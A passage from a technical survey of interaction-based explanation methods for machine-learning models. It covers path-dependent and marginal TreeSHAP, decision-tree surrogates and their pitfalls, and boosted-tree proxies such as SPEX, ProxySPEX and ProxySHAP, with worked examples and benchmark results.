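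These shares depend on the splits higher in the tree, because a node only counts the training rows that reached it. Path-dependent removal therefore accounts for some of the correlation between features, but how much depends on the order of the splits.

For the AND game at the input (1, 1), suppose each feature equals 1 in half of the training rows and both equal 1 in 45% of them. A tree that first splits on feature 1 sends half the rows to the branch where feature 1 equals 1, and feature 2 equals 1 in 90% of those rows. Under every removal method in the table, v(∅) = 0.45 and v({1, 2}) = 1.

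| Removal | v({1}) | v({2}) | SHAP value of 1 | SHAP value of 2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, feature 1 split first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| Path-dependent, feature 2 split first | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.275 | 0.275 | −0.35 |

The two trees compute the same function, but path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the feature at the root more than six times the score of the other. With feature 1 at the root, v({1}) equals the conditional value, because the counts for feature 2 include only rows where feature 1 is on. But v({2}) equals the marginal value, because the counts at the root include all rows, whether or not feature 2 is on. The resulting interaction score is 0.05, which matches neither the marginal nor the conditional score.

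The interaction is the same for both trees only because the two features are equally common. If feature 2 were on in 60% of the rows and the other numbers stayed the same, the interaction would be 0.05 for the tree with feature 1 at the root and 0.10 for the tree with feature 2 at the root.

Path-dependent removal can also produce a non-zero interaction score for an additive model. Suppose a single tree computes x1 + x2 on the original training data and splits on feature 1 first. At (1, 1), the four values are 1, 1.9, 1.5 and 2, so the interaction is 2 − 1.9 − 1.5 + 1 = −0.4. If two trees with one split each compute the same sum, the interaction is 0. A non-zero marginal score therefore proves that the model combines features non-additively, but a non-zero path-dependent score does not.

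Zern and colleagues call this dependence on tree structure undesirable in an explanation. They describe path-dependent TreeSHAP as an attempt to approximate conditional SHAP values that implicitly assumes independent features. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) also state that equivalent trees can receive different explanations, and they credit Filom and colleagues (2024) and Liu and colleagues (2025) with showing this. They add that path-dependent SHAP is still the most widely used variant because it is fast. If the features are independent in the training data, the path-dependent scores match the marginal ones.

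### Groups of any size

*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) extended the path-dependent algorithm from pairs to groups of any size. Its method, TreeSHAP-IQ, uses the fact that each leaf's contribution to v is a product. For the empty coalition, this contribution is u, the leaf's value times all the training shares on its path. Adding feature j to a coalition multiplies the contribution by a factor q(j). If the input follows the path at every split on j, q(j) is 1 divided by the product of the training shares at those splits. Otherwise, q(j) is 0.

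The discrete derivative of a pair at a coalition T is then

(q(i) − 1) · (q(j) − 1) · (the leaf's contribution at T).

In the AND game with feature 1 at the root, u is 0.45, q(1) is 1/0.5 = 2 and q(2) is 1/0.9. The interaction is 0.45 · (2 − 1) · (1/0.9 − 1) = 0.05, as in the table. For larger groups, the product has one factor q(i) − 1 for each member i. TreeSHAP-IQ stores the products for all coalition sizes as polynomials and updates them in a single pass through the tree.

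TreeSHAP-IQ was about 10,000 times faster than a naive calculation on a German credit dataset with 20 features, but no faster on a California housing dataset with only eight. For one credit applicant, Muschalik and colleagues computed k-SII scores up to order 7. The interactions became weak at order 5 and almost disappeared at orders 6 and 7, unlike in the random forest that Bordt and von Luxburg examined. The loan's size mattered mainly through its interactions, which were positive with the installment rate and negative with the loan's duration.

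TreeSHAP-IQ also works for other indices, but like SHAP-IQ, it computes Faith-SHAP scores only for groups of the maximum size. The leaf formula of Thies and colleagues also works for smaller groups.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP, published in May 2026, replaces the stored polynomials with a numerical integral. The integral runs over p, the probability with which each feature outside the group is on, because SII weights all values of p from 0 to 1 equally. For one leaf and a fixed p, the average over coalitions is

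u · product of (q(j) − 1) over the group · product of (1 − p + p · q(j)) over the other features on the path.

This is a polynomial in p, so its exact integral is a weighted sum of its values at a few well-chosen points. Wettenstein and colleagues use eight points, which gives exact results for pairs if no path contains more than 17 different features. In their tests on deeper trees, the error was negligible in single precision, whereas the original TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32.

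On CPUs, the new method computed pair scores 4 to 58 times faster than TreeSHAP in the ten benchmarks where TreeSHAP finished within ten minutes. On GPUs, it was faster in 8 of 11 benchmarks and slower in the other three. Its speed advantage over TreeSHAP-IQ grows with group size. For one model of forest cover types, it was 12 times faster for pairs and about 1,200 times faster for groups of six.

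### The cost of a background dataset

Interventional algorithms take longer because they compare the input with many reference rows. Zern and colleagues reduce the running time by grouping the rows. Two reference rows that take the same branches along a path give the leaf the same required and excluded features, so the algorithm can count them together. It counts the rows once for the whole background dataset and reuses the counts for every input it explains.

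The table shows how the running time for interaction scores grows for one tree and one explained input, ignoring constant factors. Here n is the number of features, l the number of nodes, d the depth, b the number of background rows and s the group size.

| Algorithm | Removal | Groups | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | path-dependent | pairs | l · d² · n |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | path-dependent | any size | l · d · C(n − 1, s − 1) |
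| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | path-dependent | any size | l · d^(s − 1) |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | marginal | pairs | b · l · d · n |
| Zern and colleagues, row by row | marginal | pairs | b · l · d² |
| Zern and colleagues, grouped rows | marginal | pairs | 3^d · d², plus b · l once |

The factor 3^d appears because at each split the algorithm may have to follow three cases: the input and the background rows go the same way, only the input takes a branch, or only the background rows take it. This factor is 81 at depth 4 but 59,049 at depth 10, so grouping suits shallow trees best.

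Zern and colleagues measured the time for 100 explanations on seven datasets, using three quarters of each dataset as background. Their method computed pair scores faster than path-dependent TreeSHAP on all seven datasets when the time to group the background rows was excluded, and on five when it was included. On the largest dataset, with about 515,000 rows, grouping took 207 seconds. Computing the pair scores then took 14 seconds, compared with 31 for path-dependent TreeSHAP. These comparisons predate Quadrature-TreeSHAP.

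Using a random sample of the background rows is a simpler way to save time, but it introduces sampling error. Zern and colleagues measured this error, for single-feature scores only, on trees with a linear formula in each leaf, which their method also covers. On a dataset about computer activity, SHAP values from 100 background rows had an average R² of 0.79 against those from the full background. With 1,000 rows, the average was 0.98.

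### Defaults in current software

Since version 0.47, SHAP's tree explainer has by default used marginal removal if the user supplies background data and path-dependent removal if the user passes only the model. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows, although the computer-activity result suggests that 100 can be too few.

The explainer also works with the model's raw output by default, so for a two-class model built with XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, the interactions are in log-odds rather than probabilities. Wettenstein and colleagues have added their algorithm to XGBoost for the release after 3.2.0. SHAP passes path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models to XGBoost itself, so SHAP users will get the faster algorithm without changing their code.

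The tree explainer in shapiq uses path-dependent removal unless the user selects the interventional mode and provides a reference dataset. It returns only Shapley values by default, so users have to request interactions. The path-dependent mode offers SII, k-SII and the Banzhaf index. Only the interventional mode offers STI, Faith-SHAP and Faith-Banzhaf, and its scores do not depend on the order of the splits.

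## Decision trees as surrogates for a black-box model

A decision tree can explain a model that contains no trees. A program trains the tree on the black box's outputs, and a person then reads the tree as the explanation. The main attraction is that a tree can express an interaction as a condition. For the "not bad" example, three leaves reproduce the value function exactly:

- "bad" absent: 0
- "bad" present, "not" absent: −2
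- both present: 1

In the tree, "not" appears only in the branch where "bad" is present, which shows that "not" has an effect only alongside "bad". LIME's two coefficients for these words do not show this dependence. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for reasoning over decision trees, treats each path from root to leaf as a rule that joins the path's conditions with "and".

A global surrogate approximates the black box across a whole dataset, while a local one does so only near one input. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) reports that narrowing the region a surrogate covers improved the trade-off between its complexity and its fidelity (how closely it reproduces the black box's outputs).

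### LIMEtree

*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) samples altered copies of the input as LIME does, but fits a single regression tree instead of a linear formula. Each leaf holds the predicted probabilities of several classes. LIME explains each class separately, and those explanations can contradict one another. LIMEtree uses the same splits for all classes, so a reader can compare two leaves to see which changes to the input would alter the predicted class.

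Sokol and Flach also guarantee that the tree can reproduce the value function exactly if it may grow until every coalition has its own leaf, because each leaf can then store the black box's output for its coalition. With d on/off features, this can take 2^d leaves, which is 256 for an image with eight superpixels and more than a million for one with 20.

Full fidelity is possible for images because each coalition corresponds to exactly one altered image, but it is generally not possible for tabular data, where an on/off feature stands for a range of values. Two altered rows can have the same on/off features but different model outputs, and the tree can return only one value for both.

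A tree with a leaf for every coalition is no easier to read than a list of all the outputs. Trees can therefore represent any interaction, but the guarantee does not cover the small trees that people can use. Sokol and Flach ran a pilot study with eight people, too few to establish how well readers understand these explanations.

### Neural decision trees inside LIME

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* tries to improve fidelity by softening the splits. The method trains an ordinary tree on LIME's weighted copies, then converts it into a small neural network. The first hidden layer has one unit per split, the second has one unit per leaf, and the output layer holds the leaf values. The network replaces the hard threshold at each split with the smooth function tanh(γu), where u is the feature's distance from the threshold and γ sets the sharpness. Gradient descent then adjusts all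 the splits and leaf values together to reduce the weighted squared error.

The experiments explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets. The table shows the average local R² for three surrogates.

| Dataset | Linear formula | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
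| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Covertype | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on every dataset except Ames Housing. The ordinary tree was better than the linear formula on six datasets but much worse on Diabetes and Ames Housing. On those two, the linear formula already fitted well, so the network was probably close to additive near the explained inputs, and trees represent additive functions inefficiently.

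The soft splits that improve fidelity also make the tree harder to read. With γ = 1, the value used in the experiments, a soft split on a feature that runs from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.5 rises almost linearly from −0.46 to 0.46, whereas a hard split jumps from −1 to 1. Several leaves therefore contribute to each prediction, so a single path from root to leaf no longer gives the exact rule, although the paper argues that readers can still follow one.

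The neural tree's explanations were also less stable on some datasets. When the experimenters repeated the sampling on Digits, the average cosine similarity between explanations was 0.82 for the neural tree, compared with 0.96 for the ordinary tree and 0.98 for the linear formula. On the other datasets, it was at least 0.93 for all three. However, this test compared lists with one importance score per feature, and trees with different splits can produce similar lists.

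### Interactions that greedy training misses

Most tree-building algorithms, including the standard one, CART, are greedy, meaning that they choose each split for its immediate reduction in error and never revise it. This approach works for the AND game with four equally common coalitions, where splitting on either feature removes a third of the variance.

Greedy splitting fails for exclusive-or. The average output is 1/2 whether either feature is on or off, so splitting on one feature doesn't reduce the error. A program that requires an improvement stops at the root and predicts 1/2 for every input. One that continues has to choose a split arbitrarily. With only two features, either choice leads to the correct tree, because the second split separates the outputs perfectly. With eight irrelevant features added, a given path in a tree of depth 3 contains both relevant features only 38% of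 the time, because one of them has to be chosen by chance in the first two splits.

In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) turn this example into a general result for independent, evenly balanced on/off features. They code each feature as −1 or 1 and write the target function as a sum of products. Greedy training can succeed with few samples if the terms can be put in an order where each introduces at most one new feature. For example, x1 + x2 + x1x2x3 meets this condition, but x1x2, which is exclusive-or in this coding, does not.

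When a function violates the condition, the number of samples that CART and random forests need grows at least exponentially with the number of features. For a tree with the best possible fit, it grows only logarithmically, but finding such a tree is computationally infeasible in general. Functions that barely meet the condition are also difficult. For a·x1 + x2 + x1x2x3 with a small a, the required number of samples grows at least in proportion to 1/a².

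Tan and colleagues cite a proof that a two-layer neural network can learn exclusive-or from a number of samples roughly proportional to the number of features. A network can therefore rely on an interaction that a greedy surrogate is unlikely to find. Querying the black box provides more data for fitting the surrogate, but the amount needed grows exponentially and soon becomes impractical.

*On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) explains that even when the features are continuous, CART's first split on exclusive-or in a large sample fits only noise and tends to fall near the edge of a feature's range. Algorithms that look further ahead can avoid this. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) proves that forcing the first split to the middle of one feature's range lets greedy training classify every case correctly at depth 2. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce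 Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) also uses exclusive-or to show how looking two levels ahead recovers an interaction that a greedy first split misses.

LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, which can also help. Suppose the model computes the exclusive-or of two features that are both on in the input. If each feature is on in 70% of the weighted copies, a first split on either one removes 14% of the variance. A local tree may therefore find an exclusive-or that a global tree trained on balanced data would miss.

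A tree's depth limits the size of the interactions it can represent, however the tree is trained. If a model outputs 1 only when four on/off features are all on, and all 16 combinations are equally likely, the best depth-3 tree splits on three of the features and predicts 1/2 when all three are on. Its R² is 0.47, and it leaves out the fourth feature. If the model instead outputs 1 only when an odd number of the four features is on, no depth-3 tree has an R² above 0. Depth-4 trees can match both models exactly, with five leaves for the first and 16 for the second.

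### Additive models need many leaves

A linear formula with six coefficients and a constant describes z1 + z2 + z3 + z4 + z5 + z6 exactly, but a decision tree needs 2^6 = 64 leaves to do the same. Every path has to split on all six features, because if a path omitted one, switching that feature would change the model's output but not the tree's.

If each of the six features is on half the time, independently of the others, each contributes a sixth of the variance. A tree of depth 3 splits on three features along each path, so with eight leaves it reaches an R² of only 1/2. A tree of depth 5, with 32 leaves, reaches 5/6.

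Better training would not remove this problem. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, proved that when the data come from additive models, the error of a large class of tree algorithms shrinks much more slowly with more data than the error of the best possible method. They attribute this to averaging within each leaf, which makes it hard to detect patterns that extend across the whole dataset, rather than to greedy splitting.

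A tree that exactly reproduces a black box can be enormous even when the black box is simple. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed how to convert any random forest or boosted model into the smallest single tree with identical predictions. But if a boosted model adds 20 trees that each split once on a different feature, a single tree that reproduces its numerical output needs 2^20 leaves, or about a million. Vidal and Schiffer also proved that checking whether a given tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do this efficiently in every case.

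### Interactions that the model does not have

A tree that is too small for an additive model can also suggest false interactions. Suppose the model is z1 + z2 + z3, with independent features that are each on half the time. A tree splits first on feature 1, then on feature 2 where feature 1 is off and on feature 3 where it is on. Each leaf averages over the feature that its path omits:

| Feature 1 | Second split | Tree's output |
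|---|---|---|
| off | feature 2 off | 0.5 |
| off | feature 2 on | 1.5 |
| on | feature 3 off | 1.5 |
| on | feature 3 on | 2.5 |

As a formula, the tree is

0.5 + z1 + z2 − z1z2 + z1z3.

The surrogate tree contains an interaction of −1 between features 1 and 2 and one of +1 between features 1 and 3, although the black-box model has neither. A reader would conclude from the tree that feature 2 matters only when feature 1 is off and that feature 3 matters only when feature 1 is on.

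Measuring fidelity would not reveal the mistake, because this tree has an R² of 2/3, the same as a tree that splits on feature 2 in both branches and has no interactions. Since features 2 and 3 are equally good choices for the second split, small differences in the sample determine which tree the program builds. Adding a third level would make the tree exact, and the false interactions would cancel.

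*Function Trees* (2024) represents a function as a tree of simpler functions and tests this method on simulated data with a known formula. When applied to a random forest trained on the data, the method found several three-feature interactions that were not in the formula and showed one real three-feature interaction as weaker than it was. The false interactions may have come from the forest itself, in which case the surrogate reproduced the forest correctly. A surrogate's interactions can therefore differ from those in the data because of errors in the surrogate or in the model it approximates.

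### Linear formulas in the leaves

Model-based trees put a small model, usually a linear formula, in each leaf instead of a constant, so the splits only have to represent what a linear formula cannot. A sum of six features needs only one leaf. The exclusive-or of features 1 and 2 needs two leaves, because its output is z2 when feature 1 is off and 1 − z2 when it is on.

Linear leaves can also solve the greedy learner's problem with exclusive-or. If the learner fits a linear formula in each branch before it evaluates a split, splitting on either feature reduces the error to zero. The problem returns with larger groups of features. If the output is 1 when an odd number of three features are on, splitting on one feature leaves an exclusive-or or its reverse in each branch, and a linear formula can't fit either.

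*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms for building model-based trees. SLIM tries every possible split and keeps the one with the smallest error after refitting. GUIDE, MOB and CTree use statistical tests to choose a feature, then look for the best threshold. Herbinger and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on simulated data, with 1,000 training cases, 500 test cases and a maximum tree depth of 6. The black boxes were XGBoost models and regression models with the correct terms.

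The first target was x1 + 4x2 + 3x2x3 plus a little noise, with each feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. The effect of x2 rises smoothly from 1 to 7 as x3 increases, but a tree can only change it in steps. A single linear formula would have an R² of 0.85. Splitting x3 into n equal ranges leaves about 0.15/n² of the variance unexplained, so R² would be 0.963 with two leaves and 0.999 with 16. SLIM closely matched these figures when explaining the regression model, with a test R² of 0.963 for about two leaves and 0.999 for about 16. Raising R² from 0.963 to 0.999 therefore took about 14 more leaves, each with its own formula, to describe a single interaction.

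In the second test, the slope of x2 depended on a yes/no feature and on whether x1 was above its average, so four linear formulas describe the target exactly. At the least strict stopping setting, SLIM and GUIDE always used four leaves for the XGBoost model. MOB and CTree often split on x2, which produced more leaves and lower fidelity.

Herbinger and colleagues recommend SLIM and GUIDE for finding subgroups, and MOB and CTree for smooth interactions, where these two were more stable. They also suggest comparing these trees with additive models that include pairwise terms, which can represent a smooth interaction directly. If a feature's own effect is curved, a tree with linear leaves splits to follow the curve, and a reader may mistake those splits for interactions. Using splines (smooth curves) in the leaves reduces this problem.

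For single predictions, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) proposes a local surrogate made of linear pieces. The surrogate's root mean squared error was on average 32% lower than that of the local explanation methods it was compared with.

### Different trees for the same model

Two correlated features often give nearly the same split. If the sample changes slightly, the program may switch from one feature to the other, and every split below it can change too. The new tree may be just as accurate but have very different rules.

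In Herbinger and colleagues' first test, tree size varied widely between runs while fidelity changed little. At a medium stopping setting, SLIM produced trees with 5 to 16 leaves for the regression model, with an average test R² of 0.996 and a standard deviation of 0.006. The features were independent and the regression model already had the correct terms, so neither correlation nor large differences in the black box between runs caused the variation in size.

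Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, reduce this instability by using the fact that a surrogate can get as many labels as it needs from the black box. At each split, their method does the following:

1. Generate artificial cases that resemble the training data and get the black box's predictions for them.
2. Compare the best split with each alternative, and estimate the probability that a new sample would favor the alternative.
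3. If these probabilities add up to more than a chosen limit, generate more cases and repeat.

The required sample size depends on how close the competing splits are. With one alternative split, reducing the probability of a different choice from 20% to 5% takes about four times as many cases. If two splits are equally good, no sample size is enough, so the method stops sampling at a fixed maximum and uses whichever split is ahead.

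*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) later tested approximation trees with a maximum depth of 3. Across 100 repetitions on breast cancer data, the trees' structure was not stable. The paper suggests that this is partly because each split depends on the earlier ones.

Zhou and colleagues point out that instability matters less if the tree replaces the black box. The tree then makes the predictions itself, even if chance influenced its structure. If the black box stays in use, a split that changes from run to run is weak evidence of how it works.

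### Fidelity and the features the model uses

A stable tree with high fidelity can still use different features from the model. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant exactly when feature 1 is on, and feature 2 has the same value as feature 1 in 95% of cases. A tree that splits only on feature 2 agrees with the model 95% of the time. But an applicant who changed only feature 2 would get the same decision from the model.

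*How do I fool you?* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that uses race and gender, and a misleading surrogate that instead uses previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The paper explains that high fidelity ensures only that the two models' predictions are strongly correlated. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same point about correlated features and adds that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the black box unnecessary. It also notes that imperfect explanations can still be useful, for example when they show that an image classifier relied on the wrong part of a picture.

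A surrogate with high average fidelity can also miss what makes the original model better than a simple one. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied how well linear surrogates reproduce neural networks for regression. Some surrogates had high fidelity but lost the network's advantage in predicting the real target. In several cases, they predicted it worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The study did not focus on trees, but a tree can have the same problem if the network's advantage comes from an interaction that affects few data points.

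Fidelity is therefore more useful when reported for each leaf. *ReasonX* estimates it as the probability that the black box makes the same prediction as the leaf. A tree can agree with the black box in 95% of cases overall but in only 40% of cases at a leaf that covers 5% of the data, and the 40% figure is the relevant one for someone whose case falls in that leaf.

Users can also measure fidelity on altered cases in which correlated features vary independently. In the lending example, if each feature is on in half of these cases, agreement would fall from 95% to 50%, which would reveal that the tree split on the wrong feature. As with marginal removal, some of the altered cases may be unrealistic, so a low score does not always mean the tree is wrong about real applicants.

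## Boosted trees as proxies for estimating interactions

A tree that no one reads can be as large and irregular as it needs to be. Several recent methods use trees in this way, as proxies that speed up the calculation of interaction scores:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions.
2. Call the model on each coalition S to get its value v(S).
3. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict v(S) from on/off entries that show which features are present.
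4. Compute the trees' interaction scores exactly, and use them as estimates of the model's scores.

Only the second step calls the model. Boosting trains each tree on the previous trees' errors and adds up all their outputs. This removes one weakness of single trees, because six boosted trees with one split each can exactly represent a sum of six on/off features.

### Fewer calls than regression on every group

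A review of 256 words has 32,640 word pairs and 2,763,520 triples. Without a penalty, a regression that scores every pair needs more than 32,640 model calls. A lasso penalty lowers the number of calls, but the program still has to build a column for every group of words.

Boosted trees start with only 256 columns. A pair enters the fitted formula only if some tree splits on one of its words below a split on the other, so most pairs never enter. The saving holds only if a small number of groups account for most of v and the trees can find them.

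### SPEX and sparse Fourier recovery

Kang and colleagues relied on the first assumption alone. Their method, SPEX (ICML 2025), uses no trees. It writes the value function as

v(S) = sum over all groups T of (−1)^(number of features that S and T share) · F(T),

where the numbers F(T) are Fourier coefficients. In the AND game with two features, the coefficients are 1/4 for the empty group, −1/4 for each feature and 1/4 for the pair. In exclusive-or, they are 1/2 for the empty group, −1/2 for the pair and 0 for the single features.

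Fourier coefficients contain the same information as Möbius coefficients but are less sensitive to noise. A Fourier coefficient averages v over all coalitions, whereas a Möbius coefficient adds and subtracts individual values, so the errors in those values accumulate. According to Kang and colleagues, this accumulation made an earlier algorithm based on Möbius coefficients fail in practice.

SPEX finds the large coefficients without listing the groups:

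1. It evaluates v on 256 coalitions with a special structure. The Fourier transform of these values has 256 entries, each of which is the sum of many coefficients F(T). If only a few coefficients are large, many entries contain just one of them.
2. It repeats this with shifted coalitions, in which a chosen set of features switches from on to off or the reverse. The sign of F(T) flips if the chosen set contains an odd number of T's features, so the pattern of flips over several shifts identifies T.
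3. It takes the shifts from an error-correcting code, of the kind used in telecommunications, so it can identify T even if noise corrupts some of the signs.

SPEX does this for three random choices of the 256 coalitions and combines the results. The number of model calls grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 100 to 1,000 features requires only 50% more calls.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, and on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On long inputs, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score single features. On short inputs, it did about as well as high-order Faith-Banzhaf scores, but the time needed to compute those scores rose steeply with input length. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among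 the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They gave the model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model may have been overfitted to the original puzzle.

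### ProxySPEX and hierarchical interactions

SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for an input with 100 features, which takes a lot of computation when the model is a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by also using the fact that important groups of features usually contain smaller important groups.

To measure this, they listed a model's largest Fourier coefficients and calculated, for each group on the list, the fraction of its subgroups with one feature fewer that were also listed. If the list consists of the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the last group counts as one half because {1} is on the list and {3} is not. The other three count as 1, so the average is 7/8. The average was above 80% for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images.

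This kind of hierarchy suits greedy trees, which learn best when each term of a function adds at most one new feature to the earlier ones. Unlike exclusive-or, an AND game meets this condition because every subgroup of its features has a Fourier coefficient of the same size as the full group's.

ProxySPEX switches each feature on or off at random with equal chance, calls the model and trains boosted trees on the outputs. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients, keeps the largest ones and converts them into an interaction index such as SII or Faith-SHAP. In the tests, about 200 coefficients reproduced the outputs as well as the full set did. An optional last step refits the kept coefficients to the sampled outputs, but it cannot add a group of features that the trees missed.

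The experiments used film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. For d features, the number of model calls was between 2 and 8 times d · log2(d). A 256-word review therefore took between 4,096 and 16,384 calls, which is at most about half the number of word pairs in the review.

On average, ProxySPEX's R² on new coalitions was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a lasso with single features. It reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. Total running time fell less, by a factor of about three for DistilBERT and five for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match.

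Butler and colleagues also applied the method to parts of a model, treating the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B as features. They defined v for a coalition of heads as the model's accuracy on 120 history questions with the other heads in those layers switched off. Evaluating 5,000 coalitions took about two and a half hours. They used the fitted formula to decide which heads to remove. On new questions, the pruned models were more accurate than those pruned with a lasso or with the best of 5,000 random choices.

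Boosted trees did poorly on an artificial function built to break the hierarchy. The function had ten terms, each for a random group of five features, and no terms for their subgroups. Each term depended on whether an even or odd number of its features were on, as in exclusive-or. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that if the trees fit badly, the interactions they contain may not represent the model.

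### Correcting the proxy with its own errors

An uncorrected proxy gives the interactions of the proxy, not those of the model. The linearity of interaction indices provides a way to correct them. If f is the proxy, then for any group S,

score of S in v = score of S in f + score of S in (v − f).

The residual, v − f, is the proxy's error at each coalition. Suppose a proxy for "not bad" predicts 0 for the empty text, 0 for "not", −1 for "bad" and 1 for both words. Its interaction is 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. The proxy is wrong only for "bad" alone, where the true value is −2, so the residual there is −1. The residual's interaction is 0 − 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. The two interactions add up to 3, the correct score.

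With many features, there are too many coalitions to evaluate the residual at every one, so its score has to be estimated by sampling. The error of a sampling method such as SHAP-IQ grows with the size of the values it averages. If the residuals are a tenth as large as v, the sampling error is also about a tenth as large. Sampling v directly would take about 100 times as many draws to reach the same error.

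Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) introduced this correction for single features in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. Their method, RegressionMSR, works with any proxy whose scores are easy to compute. They tested a linear formula and boosted trees as proxies on eight tabular datasets, with 40 model calls per feature. The table shows the mean squared error of the Shapley values, relative to the size of the true values.

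| Method | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| Linear proxy with correction | 0.00054 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 |
| Boosted trees with correction | 0.00014 |

The boosted trees' error was 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, a version of KernelSHAP that samples coalitions more efficiently, and 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling. With very few model calls, however, the trees were less accurate than KernelSHAP because they had too little data to learn from.

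For scores that weight coalition sizes differently from the Shapley value, Witter and colleagues report an error 390 times lower than that of the best earlier method. That figure comes only from datasets with at least 30 features. For these datasets, they used random forests as the explained models so that they could compute the true scores, and a proxy made of trees has an advantage in approximating a model that is also made of trees.

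If the same coalitions are used to train the trees and to correct them, the correction can be biased, because the trees have already reduced their errors at those coalitions and the residuals there are smaller than elsewhere. Witter and colleagues solve this with cross-fitting. They divide the sample into ten parts and train ten proxies, each on nine parts, then correct each proxy with the part it has not seen. The average of the ten estimates is unbiased. With trees, cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 of 112 comparisons, and the error without it was typically 1.8 times as large. However, training a single proxy on all the samples was between 2.6 and 9.9 times faster than cross-fitting.

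### ProxySHAP and its benchmark

In May 2026, Thies and colleagues extended the correction from single features to groups. Their method, ProxySHAP, trains boosted trees with the XGBoost library and computes the scores directly from the leaves, without Fourier coefficients. A tree of depth d can have up to 4^d Fourier coefficients, or 4,096 at depth 6, so ProxySPEX discards the smaller ones. In tests on nine datasets, computing the scores from the leaves was usually 2 to more than 10,000 times faster. It was slightly slower only for triples in trees of depth 3 on some large datasets.

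ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions for training and correction. Thies and colleagues found that errors increased when they trained on one part of the sample and corrected with the other. But a single split leaves less data for each step. Cross-fitting uses every coalition for both steps, so it might also improve interaction scores.

The benchmark covered 30 explained predictions for each of 54 datasets. The baselines were ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and permutation sampling. The measure was the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true scores.

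| Explained model | Datasets | Features |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tables | 22 | 12 to 25 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost or LightGBM) | 24 | 30 to 1,776 |
| Image and text networks | 6 | 14 to 25 |
| Graph neural networks for molecules | 2 | 25 and 35 |

ProxySHAP had the lowest error in most settings, often by several orders of magnitude. It was more accurate than ProxySPEX with small budgets and usually more accurate than KernelSHAP-IQ with large ones. ProxySHAP and ProxySPEX were compared using the same default XGBoost settings, which isolates the effect of reading the scores from the leaves. However, ProxySPEX therefore ran without the tuning that is part of its original design.

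On the three datasets with more than 1,000 features (1,024, 1,617 and 1,776), ProxySHAP estimated pair scores faster and more accurately than ProxySPEX. KernelSHAP-IQ is impractical at this size because 1,776 features form about 1.6 million pairs.

A separate test used two versions of CLIP and 200 image-caption pairs from MS COCO. Each pair had about 60 to 72 features, which were image patches and pieces of text. The true scores were unknown, so Thies and colleagues added and removed features in the order of importance given by each explanation. If an explanation is good, CLIP's score for how well the image and caption match should rise quickly as the top features are added and fall quickly as they are removed.

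With budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 calls, ProxySHAP gave a better trade-off between quality and running time than ProxySPEX and the regression method originally designed for this task. An explanation of 72 features has 2,556 pair scores, so at the smallest budget a regression has more coefficients than data points. Correction made ProxySHAP take about ten times as long here without improving its explanations.

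### When correction makes the scores worse

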